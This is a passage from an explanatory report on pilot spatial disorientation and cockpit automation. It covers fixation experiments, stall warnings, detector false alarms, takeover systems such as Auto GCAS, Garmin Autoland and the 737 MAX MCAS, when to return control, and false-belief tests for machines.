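The participants in both experiments knew on every trial that the aircraft was in an unusual attitude, and their seats did not move, so no false sensation contradicted the command. The results therefore show how quickly people respond after they recognise a problem, but not whether an icon, a voice or a vest can make a pilot give up a false belief.

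### Breaking a fixation by removing information

A pilot may not notice a correction because all of his attention is on one goal. *GHOST* (Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, 2003) describes a simulator pilot who was convinced that waypoint 5 was the refuelling area, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When he arrived and the fuel level did not rise, he concluded that he had missed the waypoint and flew back to it. He repeated this until he ran out of fuel.

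Dehais and colleagues call such behaviour perseveration. They cite a BEA report that linked it to more than 40% of deaths in civil air crashes. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* presents the work as an Airbus research programme. It attributes perseveration to stress, which makes it harder to shift attention. If that is right, the pilot would probably ignore another alarm too. Dehais and colleagues therefore proposed removing the display the pilot was staring at.

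An experiment tested this with pilots who had between 5 and 3,500 flight hours. Nineteen of them flew a simulated trip from Toulouse-Blagnac airport to nearby Francazal, where poor visibility made landing dangerous. The safe decision was to return to Blagnac. For 12 of the pilots, an operator could blank the navigation display for a few seconds and replace it with two short messages, which said that landing was dangerous and that the pilot should look at the central display. The central display then explained that visibility at Francazal was low and told the pilot to fly back to Blagnac.

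| | Returned to Blagnac | Landed by luck | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention (7 pilots) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| With the intervention (12 pilots) | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The pilots who turned back said the intervention had changed their minds and the brief loss of the display had not caused them stress. One of the pilots who crashed had already circled Francazal five times when the operator intervened, and he said he had noticed nothing. This suggests that a correction works better before the pilot becomes too fixated. The other two who kept trying to land said they had only wanted to test the simulator.

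The difference between the groups is large, but the groups may have differed before the intervention began. Five of the seven pilots in the group without help crashed or landed after a single circuit, whereas every pilot in the other group had flown at least two before the operator stepped in. The experiment also combined a blank display with new messages, so it is unclear which of them broke the fixation.

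The wording of the messages mattered. The pilots ignored an early message, "Don't land", because they took it for a fault in the simulator. They obeyed at once when the researchers changed it to "Fly back to Blagnac" or "Immediate overshoot" (abandon the approach). A pilot fixed on one goal may need a message that gives a new goal rather than one that only forbids the old one.

A human operator triggered all of these interventions, using software that compared the flight with the mission's requirements. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay later found in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* that similar countermeasures reduced excessive focus in people operating an unmanned ground vehicle.

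Ahrenbach's planned monitor would dim the less important readings, which is a gentler form of removal. Dehais and colleagues' method removes what the pilot is looking at, which is more likely to break a fixation but also more dangerous if the pilot needs that information.

Ahrenbach's monitor would restore the displays when the pilot corrected the unsafe input, because Ahrenbach assumes that a pilot who makes the correction is aware of the problem. That assumption can be wrong, since the pilot flying Air France 447 lowered the nose for a while without ever showing that he had recognised the stall.

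### When a correction strengthens the false belief

The stall warning on Air France 447 was a correction that became misleading. It stopped during the stall because the computers had rejected the very low speed readings, and it resumed when the readings became valid again.

The warning stopped while the pilot held the nose up and returned when he correctly lowered it. A pilot who trusted the warning could reasonably have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

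Bayes' rule shows how strong this misleading evidence can be. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 50% chance of a stall, and expects the warning to sound in 95% of stalls and 5% of other situations. Silence then raises the pilot's probability that the aircraft is not stalled from 50% to 95%. The reasoning is sound, but the pilot wrongly assumes that silence means the computers have checked for a stall and found none, when they have stopped checking.

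Nobody knows whether the Air France pilots reasoned like this, since neither co-pilot mentioned the warning and they may not have registered it. But designers can fix the warning without knowing what the pilots thought. The system should end a stall warning only when valid data show that the wing is no longer stalled. If it loses the data first, it should report the loss, for example with "Stall data lost, last reading stalled". If it kept the original warning on instead, a false warning from a faulty vane might never stop.

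Obeying a correct command can also make it feel wrong. Suppose a pilot with the leans obeys the command "roll left". The wings come level, but the pilot now feels banked to the left. To a pilot who already doubted the system, the command seems to have banked a level aircraft, and rolling right again seems the obvious way to correct it. The system can predict this sensation from the aircraft's motion, so it can warn the pilot about it.

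### How pilots say disorientation unfolds

For *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, Dixon, Clark and Endsley interviewed 13 pilots who had experienced disorientation in flight. Their flight time ranged from 317 to 19,050 hours, with a median of 6,000. The pilots described a common sequence:

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| The pilot is disoriented without knowing it | 1 to 15 seconds with regular instrument checks, but sometimes minutes |
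| The pilot realises that something is wrong and looks at the instruments | Almost immediate |
| The pilot works out what the aircraft is really doing | Seconds to tens of seconds |
| The pilot corrects the flight path, if necessary | Seconds |
| The false sensation fades | Tens of seconds to tens of minutes |

These durations are rough because pilots cannot directly observe how long they failed to notice something, and they were sometimes recalling events from years before. The interviews also include only survivors. Dixon and colleagues cite an estimate that unrecognised disorientation accounts for 85% of disorientation accidents, so the most dangerous cases probably lasted longer than those the pilots described.

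The sequence still helps with timing each correction. During the unrecognised stage, the pilot needs a cue to look at the instruments. While the pilot is working out the aircraft's state, a clear statement or command could save several seconds. The last stage calls for patience, because a pilot can have the right belief and still feel the illusion. One pilot described a flight in cloud during which he kept feeling an urge to turn left, perhaps for 15 to 30 minutes.

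The pilots credited their recovery to a trained habit of going to the instruments, ignoring their bodily sensations and keeping their heads still. They found training most useful before an event, when it helped them anticipate disorientation, and at the end, when they had to fly the recovery. It helped little in between. Naming the illusion rarely helped, so a message such as "graveyard spiral detected" would probably be less useful than "right wing low".

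Two pilots said that recognising the giant hand illusion did help them. In this illusion, a pilot feels as if some force is preventing the hand from moving the stick. The two pilots said they knew to switch hands or give control to the co-pilot because they had recognised it.

Nine of the pilots had used an autopilot, and seven of them suggested, without being asked, a button that would make the aircraft fly straight and level. They liked that it was simple and that they would decide when to use it. The button would give pilots time to think after they recognised their disorientation, but it cannot help a pilot who still feels certain that the aircraft is level.

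### False alarms and trust

Ten of the pilots commented on how accurate a disorientation detector would have to be, and all ten considered false alarms the greatest threat to its usefulness. The most experienced said that pilots start to ignore or disable a warning that goes off too often. Dixon and colleagues also cite research in which systems prone to false alarms harmed performance more than systems prone to misses. False alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm or to rely on the system when it was silent.

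A more sensitive detector can therefore prevent fewer accidents. The table uses invented numbers to compare two detectors over 10,000 flights. As in the earlier example, pilots become disoriented on one flight in 100. The sensitive detector from that example catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other flights. A stricter detector catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 0.5%. Suppose that pilots learn to heed 30% of the sensitive detector's correct alarms and 80% of the strict one's.

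| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 55% |
| Correct alarms that pilots heed | 27 | 48 |

The strict detector helps more pilots even though it misses four times as many cases. This depends on how sharply pilots' trust falls, which designers would have to measure by testing the pilot and the system together.

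Graded corrections partly solve this problem. The system can show a small, silent icon when a false belief is only fairly likely and use a spoken command only when one is almost certain. A mistaken command can cause a wrong manoeuvre, while a mistaken icon takes only a glance from the pilot. But pilots will soon stop looking at an icon that appears on every other flight, so the threshold for showing it cannot be very low.

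Pilots also set conditions unrelated to accuracy. All eleven who discussed letting such a system collect data about them were willing in principle. Eight raised anonymity and access to the data, partly because they feared for their licences or their position at work. Seven wanted the data to be used for preventing disorientation and not for general monitoring, and four were concerned about bulky equipment. Pilots might refuse to use a system that relies on eye tracking if it does not meet these conditions.

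### A worked script

The following example combines these corrections in one event. The times and probabilities are invented.

A pilot flying alone in cloud at night, 5,000 feet above the ground, is busy changing the route in the flight computer. The aircraft rolls to the right at about 1 degree per second, too slowly for the pilot to feel. Three independent attitude sources agree, and the rate of turn matches the bank they show, so the system's estimate of the bank is probably reliable.

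| Time | Aircraft and pilot | System |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The bank passes 30 degrees. The pilot probably feels level and has not looked at the attitude indicator for 30 seconds. | Shows the icon, pointing left |
| 10 s | The bank reaches 40 degrees and the aircraft is losing height. The pilot has not seen the icon. | Plays a tone and says "Right wing low" |
| 12 s | The pilot looks up, sees the altitude falling and pulls back hard. | Says "Roll left" and dims the route display |
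| 14 s | The pilot starts to roll left. | Stops speaking but keeps the icon |
| 20 s | The wings are level. The pilot now feels banked to the left. | Asks "Which wing is low?" |
| 23 s | The pilot looks at the attitude indicator and answers "Neither". | Says "Correct. You may still feel a left bank" |
| 23–50 s | The pilot raises the nose, stops the descent and keeps the wings level. | Watches for a roll back to the right |
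| 50 s | The pilot is still checking the attitude indicator regularly. | Removes the icon and restores the route display |

The system moves from a statement to a command at 12 seconds because the pull gives it information about what the pilot believes and wants. If the probability that the pilot wrongly felt level was 60% before the pull, it is 94% afterward, using the earlier figures for a hard pull in a descending turn. The pull also suggests that the pilot wants to stop the descent, which "roll left" will help to do. If the pilot had not begun to roll within a few seconds, the system would have had to choose between resisting the pull and taking control.

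The system asks its question at 20 seconds, before the explanation, because a pilot who had just been told that the wings were level could repeat this without believing it. A pilot who still trusted the sensation would probably answer "left", and the system would then explain the illusion and keep the icon on.

Rolling left at 14 seconds shows only that the pilot obeyed. Suppose that this leaves a 50% chance that the pilot's belief has changed. A pilot whose belief had changed would have a 95% chance of answering "neither" and a 95% chance of holding the wings level until 50 seconds despite feeling a left bank. For a pilot whose belief had not changed, the chances would be 30% and 20%. If the two observations are independent given the pilot's belief, together they raise the probability of a changed belief from 50% to 94%.

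## Taking control and giving it back

If the pilot in that example had kept pulling instead of rolling left, the system would have had to limit the pull or fly the recovery itself. Systems already in service do both, but almost none estimate what the pilot believes. They compare the aircraft's speed, attitude or path with a limit and act when the aircraft is about to cross it. They therefore respond the same way whether the pilot is disoriented, unconscious, or right for a reason the sensors cannot detect.

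### Hard and soft limits in airliners

In normal law, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. It also keeps the angle of attack below the stall angle. The crew can get past these hard limits only by forcing the computers into another control law, as the crew of the Lufthansa A321 did by switching off air data units.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can override with enough force. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, and near the stall the column becomes harder to pull.

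Critics of hard limits often cite China Airlines flight 006. In 1985, this Boeing 747 rolled and dived towards the Pacific after an engine lost power and the crew mishandled the resulting yaw. The pilots recovered with about 10,000 feet to spare by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail. Near the bottom of a dive, the radius of the pull-out is

R = V² / ((n − 1)g)

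where V is the speed, n is the load in g and g is the acceleration of gravity. At the same speed, a limit of 2.5 g would have made the radius three times as large (4.5/1.5).

Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it in level flight. That is plausible as long as the protections have good data. Airbus also argues that a hard limit lets a pilot use full control at once in an emergency, without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. The captain who landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, after birds disabled both engines, could pull the stick fully back without stalling.

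Neither design does much about most of the false beliefs in earlier sections. A graveyard spiral can begin at 30 degrees of bank, well inside both sets of limits, and an aircraft can fly level towards a mountain without exceeding any limit. To prevent those accidents, a system has to compare the aircraft's path with the ground.

### Automatic recovery in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in American fighters takes control from the pilot and then gives it back. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

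According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation to find the aircraft's position and scans a digital terrain map around its present and projected path. It calculates from the aircraft's performance whether a recovery started now would still clear the ground. When almost no margin remains, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.

The designers had the system wait because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions.

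Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), so it descends 100 metres each second. Rolling upright takes one second, during which the aircraft descends 100 metres. With n = 5, the pull-out has a radius of about 1,020 metres and takes another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres, of height. Leaving aside safety margins, the automatic recovery can start about 240 metres above the ground. A warning that gives the pilot three seconds to react has to sound at about 540 metres.

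Any deliberate dive that ends between those heights would set off the warning but not the recovery. Waiting also reduces the need to infer what the pilot believes. Suppose that one pilot in 10,000 who dives below 540 metres is unaware of the danger, and that only one in 100,000 of the others has still not started to pull up at 240 metres. About ten in eleven of the pilots still diving at 240 metres would then be unaware. These numbers are invented, but pilots who know where the ground is rarely wait that long to pull up.

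The pilot can cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the stick, or add to it by pulling back. Lockheed Martin describes a student in the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a hard manoeuvre. Auto GCAS began to roll his F-16 upright. He then regained consciousness and pulled harder.

By April 2022, the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, most commonly after spatial disorientation, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The F-16s carried 13 pilots, because one had two people aboard. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two F-16 cases in 2020 in which the pilots had lost consciousness. The Air Force Safety Center blames disorientation for F-22 incidents over Alaska and, in December 2016, the Gulf of Mexico, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a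 stealth fighter jet*. The main advantage of acting on the aircraft's path alone is that the same manoeuvre works whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented.

These saves are the best evidence that a takeover can rescue a disoriented pilot. There is less evidence about wrong interventions. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. The tests show that the recoveries worked, but not how often the system would take over unnecessarily, as it could if its position data or terrain map were wrong.

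The US Navy has also decided to install the system in its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Commands that the pilot has to fly

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, exchanges signals with the other aircraft's equipment so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is advised.

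On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS commanded a climb, while the 757's commanded a descent. The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

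The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction and discussed it, but they did not know the other crew's instructions. Neither did the controller, because TCAS did not send its advice to his screen. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, which may have suggested a third aircraft they could not see.

TCAS could detect that the Tupolev was descending, and its software could reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite. But the version then in use did not allow a reversal while the two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as these were for much of their descent. Version 7.1 later removed this weakness. ICAO also made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Airbus developed an autopilot function that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, though the pilot can disconnect it.

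The rule sets in advance who defers to whom, whatever the crew believes, because two crews each using their own judgement could again choose the same direction.

### An aircraft that lands itself

The avionics company Garmin sells an emergency system, Autoland, for small aircraft often flown by a single pilot. More than 2,000 of these aircraft had it by June 2026, according to the trade publication AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

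*Hands off*, from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots (AOPA), describes Autoland as the last of several steps. If the aircraft banks too far or flies too fast or too slowly, a stability system nudges the controls. If the pilot fights the system for some time without switching it off, as a disoriented pilot might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot does not switch off the autopilot either, Autoland takes over. Another route to Autoland begins when the pilot has not touched anything for a long time. The display shows "Are you alert?", and if nobody responds, the aircraft descends to breathable air. A loss of cabin pressure starts the descent immediately. Anyone aboard can also press the Autoland button.

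Once active, Autoland broadcasts a distress call, chooses an airport, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot can cancel it at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button once. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists a two-minute wait before Autoland activates automatically, but in an incident that year the pilot of a Cirrus jet had only ten seconds.

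Autoland intervened wrongly in that incident. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, an unknown object struck the jet's windscreen on approach to Austin, Texas, in September 2024. About 1,540 feet above the ground, the display showed a warning that Autoland was activating, and it activated ten seconds later. The pilot cancelled it after about ten seconds, cancelled it again when it reactivated, and landed normally. The report does not establish what triggered Autoland.

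Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

Both pilots were conscious. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), they had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on because of cloud, mountains, ice and the unexplained loss of pressure. Autoland nevertheless kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation". The FAA Safety Team's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes a check for a response from the pilot after the descent. If the King Air made this check, it would have treated the pilots' decision not to intervene as an inability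 to do so.

The event is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft, but it also shows that the system can misjudge the pilot. The mistake mattered less than it might have because the pilots wanted the landing the system had chosen, but it still limited what they could do. According to the trade publication The Air Current, one pilot said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel the whole landing to change it. The operator gave this all-or-nothing design as another reason for leaving the system on.

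Garmin and the regulators had based the safety case on a pilot who could no longer fly. Suppose an automatic landing fails once in 1,000 attempts. Passengers whose pilot is unconscious would almost certainly crash without it, so it makes them far safer. But a healthy crew whose own landings fail once in 100,000 attempts would face 100 times the risk by using it. The King Air's pilots faced worse conditions than usual, so their choice may have been sensible, but the safety case did not cover it.

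The pilots may also have lacked facts they needed to supervise the landing. The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around. Autoland also does not avoid other traffic or respond to TCAS commands. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that TCAS in another aircraft may therefore have to reverse its advice, and this reversal function failed over Überlingen. The FAA was investigating the King Air event, and Garmin said it was learning from what happened.

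### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Garmin sequence, the system intervenes more strongly if the pilot keeps fighting it. But a pilot who fights an automated system may be right, as the pilots on two Boeing 737 MAX flights were.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. They add lift at high angles of attack, which makes the control column too easy to pull. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

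On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switch on his control wheel to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then gave control to the co-pilot, who trimmed back less each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and completed the flight.

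On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa and read about 75 degrees. The pilots switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. But the stabiliser was already far out of position, and at their high speed the force of the air on it made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

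Both crews correctly believed that the nose should come up. The Lion Air crew did not know why it kept going down, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They needed to know that software was moving the stabiliser and how to stop it, so a message about the aircraft's attitude would not have helped them.

Several design faults combined in these accidents:

1. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The revised software compares both and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much.
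2. MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming against it. It can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
3. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and the movements could add up until the pilots could not hold the nose up. The new software always leaves the pilot enough control to do so by pulling the column.
4. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed this cutout because it had to work while the pilot was pulling. The new limit on stabiliser movement reduces the danger of that exception.
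5. An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. The FAA made a working alert a condition of the MAX's return to service.
6. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a wrong activation within seconds. But the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree, and Boeing had not tested pilots with all of this at once. Crews now practise in a simulator, and the manual describes MCAS.

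When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not reveal which one is wrong, so EASA pressed for a third value calculated from other data, and Boeing agreed to develop it.

The second fault matters for any system that can take control more than once. Each time a pilot resists, the system gains evidence about which of them is wrong. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that the pilot is mistaken when the system first acts and explains why. A mistaken pilot resists again with a probability of 0.2 after the explanation, and a pilot who was right with a probability of 0.95. Each act of resistance then multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21:

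| Times the pilot has resisted after an explanation | Odds, pilot wrong to system wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 to 11 |

These numbers are invented, and the odds would fall more slowly in practice because a pilot with a powerful illusion may resist every time. But after 20 rounds, a designer should want independent evidence before allowing another. MCAS had no requirement for such evidence. It also gave pilots no explanation, so even a mistaken pilot would have had no new reason to stop resisting.

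### The Cognitive Cockpit

Long before these accidents, the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit research project had planned to take the pilot's state into account. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 conference paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes how the system might serve as a "safety net" for disoriented fighter pilots.

The design had three parts. One monitored the pilot through brain and heart signals, gaze, speech and use of the controls. Another monitored the aircraft and its surroundings, and a third compared what the pilot was doing with the mission plan and set the level of automation. Before the flight, the pilot agreed to a "contract" for each task, which limited what the computer could do and specified what could raise or lower the level of automation. At level 2 the computer only advised, at level 3 it acted if the pilot authorised it, and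 at level 4 it acted unless the pilot revoked the action.

Having the pilot agree in advance partly answers the objection that a takeover undermines the pilot's authority, because the pilot sets the terms on the ground, while well oriented. Fighter pilots had been wary of earlier safety nets, and Taylor and colleagues admit that overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell".

The proposed response to disorientation depended on its type:

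| The pilot's condition | Evidence expected | Flight controls | Ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disoriented without knowing it | Weak signs from the pilot, strong signs from the aircraft | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Aware and trying to cope | Strong signs from the pilot | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Aware but unable to recover | Clear signs from both | Level 4 | Level 4 |

The first row is the weak point because a pilot who is unaware of being disoriented holds a false belief, yet both protections depend on that pilot accepting advice or authorising an action. A pilot who is certain that the aircraft is level may refuse. Taylor and colleagues made this choice because the signs from such a pilot are ambiguous and because keeping the pilot involved avoids a slow or confused return of control.

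In their written scenario, a pilot called Dell is studying a new route after a missile attack and does not notice that he is losing height. The computer says "Check altitude", and Dell acknowledges. It says "Check flight plan", and he accepts. The monitor then records him looking at the route, and he starts the climb and turns to the correct heading. This is better evidence than his acknowledgement alone, because he has done what a pilot with the correct belief would do. In the version where the pilot cannot recover, the computer takes over at 1,000 feet, with the aircraft nearly upside down, and announces "Auto recovery" and "Brace, brace". Once the aircraft is level, it says "Check plan".

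A test pilot repeatedly flew the missile defence and re-routing parts of the scenario. The disorientation events were added to the written scenario but not flown, so they are not evidence that the safety net works. The computer would keep control until the pilot had recovered, but the paper gives no explicit test for recovery.

### When to return control

Systems in service return control when the aircraft is safe or the pilot asks for it. Auto GCAS returns it at a safe altitude, Asia Times reports. Pilots can turn off Garmin's Autoland by pressing a button, and the display then confirms that it is off and shows how to restart it, according to Garmin's announcement on 50skyshades. Neither system checks what the pilot believes. Even Air-Guardian, an MIT system that shares control based on where the pilot is looking, would check only whether the pilot's attention matched the automated controller's.

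Level wings are some evidence that the pilot has corrected the false belief, but only if the pilot levelled them. If the system levelled them, they would be level whether or not the belief had changed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the system should not change its estimate of what the pilot believes.

The takeover may add to the illusion, because a quick automatic roll back to level can make a pilot with the leans feel banked the other way just as control returns. Waiting for that feeling to pass could take tens of minutes, and it is unnecessary if the pilot trusts the attitude indicator. The test for returning control should therefore be whether the pilot trusts the indicator, even if the false sensation remains.

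Air France 447 shows what can happen when a pilot regains control too early, although in that case a colleague, rather than an automated system, had taken over. The flying pilot took the controls back before anything had changed his understanding of the situation, and he continued to make nose-up inputs.

A system can decide by weighing two costs. Let c be the probability that the pilot's belief is now correct, R the cost of returning control to a pilot who is still mistaken, and K the cost of withholding it from one who is right. Returning control is better when

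c > R / (R + K)

Close to the ground, R might be 100 times K, and the system would need 99% confidence before returning control. At a safe height, with a protection that can act again, a relapse might be only five times as bad as needless delay, which lowers the threshold to 83%. Auto GCAS can reasonably return control on altitude alone because it keeps monitoring the terrain and can recover the aircraft again if the pilot dives again.

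Suppose c is 50% after a takeover and the system asks which wing is low. As in the earlier script, 95% of corrected pilots and 30% of uncorrected ones correctly answer "neither". That answer raises c to 76%, which is not enough even at a safe height. The system could then let the pilot fly a small turn to a named heading and roll out level, while limiting the bank to 30 degrees. If the chances of success are also 95% and 30%, and the two tests are independent, success raises c to 91%, which is enough at a safe height but not near the ground. The limited turn would also reveal a relapse while it is still harmless.

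The system has to make clear at all times who is flying. When it takes over, it can announce "Recovering, right wing low". When the wings are level, it can warn "You may feel a left bank". It should hand back control as one pilot does to another, by saying "You have control" and having the pilot confirm it. Otherwise the pilot may form a new false belief, that the automation is still flying. The handover announcement should also state which protections remain active.

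The system should return control faster in two situations. The first is when it detects that its own data are doubtful. It then has no reason to keep control and should give it up at once, with a warning that the data are unreliable. The second is when the pilot presses the disconnect button. Refusing would repeat the problem of the 737 MAX, but a disoriented pilot can press the same button. When there is time, a compromise is for the system to state the disputed fact once, such as "Right wing low", and require a second press. This delays a pilot who is right by about a second and gives a mistaken pilot another reason to check the instruments.

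A pilot who recognises the problem can also start the takeover. Code7700 describes a helicopter control system in which double-tapping a button returns the aircraft to stable flight while the pilot regains awareness of the situation. Seven of the pilots interviewed by Dixon and colleagues suggested a similar button. Handing back control is easier in this case because the pilot, by asking for help, has already shown some awareness of being disoriented.

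| System | What triggers it | How the pilot can override it | Known wrong interventions or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus normal law | Aircraft reaches a limit of attitude, load, speed or angle of attack | Only by changing the control law | Qantas 72 (2008); Lufthansa A321 (2014) |
| Boeing 777 limits | Aircraft nears a limit of bank or speed | Extra force on the controls | Bad data could cause false resistance, which the pilot can overpower |
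| Auto GCAS | Predicted path leaves almost no room to avoid the ground | Paddle switch on the stick | No failures in 1,670 test recoveries; this does not measure unneeded ones |
| TCAS | Predicted conflict with another aircraft | Pilot flies the manoeuvre, but the rules require compliance | Did not reverse its advice at Überlingen (2002) |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, loss of pressure, prolonged unstable flight or no response from the pilot | One press of the disconnect button | Two unwanted activations on one flight (2024); false reports of incapacitation (2025) |
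| MCAS, original version | High reading from one angle-of-attack sensor | Trim switch, but only briefly; switching off the stabiliser motor | Lion Air 610 (2018); Ethiopian 302 (2019) |
| Cognitive Cockpit (concept) | Signs from the pilot, the aircraft and the mission plan | Depends on the level agreed before the flight | Never in service |

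## Testing whether a system can reason about false beliefs

A system that keeps control until the pilot's belief is correct has to tell false beliefs from true ones. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the 1980s, and researchers have adapted these tests for machines.

### The Sally-Anne test

In the best-known test, a child watches a scene in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Li, Zheng and colleagues report in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* that three- and four-year-olds almost always fail this test and six- to nine-year-olds almost always pass.

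The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's real location, without considering her belief. Passing suggests that the child can set aside their own knowledge and answer from what Sally believes. Failing is harder to interpret. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites an experiment in which three-year-olds did significantly better once the researchers removed the influence of the children's own knowledge.

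A machine can pass a false-belief test by using a shortcut, such as always naming the place where the object started. In an example from *Brain in a Vat* (2023), Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that she would look in box A, which would have been right only if she had left. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure by GPT-3.5 in a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person looking at it would believe the label.

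The same review describes 40 new false-belief stories, on which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. New stories prevent a model from reciting a memorised answer, but a shortcut that works for one such story will usually work for the next. These models are now old, but newer systems still need to be tested with control stories in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Researchers have also built false-belief tests that don't use language. In Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, an observer program watched another program move through a grid towards one of four coloured objects. For the false-belief test, the researchers changed the grid either in or out of the moving program's sight, and the observer had to predict what the moving program would do.

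### A cockpit version

Suppose a pilot sees that the autopilot is on and then looks down at a chart. The autopilot disconnects, and its warning sound fails. Air traffic control then asks for a right turn. The correct action is to move the stick, but the pilot still believes that the autopilot is flying and will probably turn the heading knob, which tells the autopilot where to steer. The system should predict that the pilot will turn the knob rather than move the stick.

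This situation needs at least four controls:

| What happens | Correct command | Command the system should predict |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects while the pilot reads the chart | Stick | Knob |
| The autopilot disconnects while the pilot watches the display | Stick | Stick |
| The autopilot stays on | Knob | Knob |
| The autopilot disconnects unseen, but the other pilot calls it out and gets an acknowledgement | Stick | Stick |
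| The autopilot stays on, but its display fails unseen and shows "off" | Knob | Knob |

A system that always predicts the command that fits the display gets three of the five predictions right, as does one that always predicts the knob. A system that tracks the pilot's gaze but ignores speech gets four right, missing only the call from the other pilot. An average score of 80% could therefore hide a complete inability to use what the pilot has heard. Designers should count a set as passed only if all five predictions are right. A system that guessed would pass once in 32 attempts on average.

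The test should also require the system to say whether the pilot is mistaken. The pilot turns the same knob in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row the pilot is right and the display is wrong.

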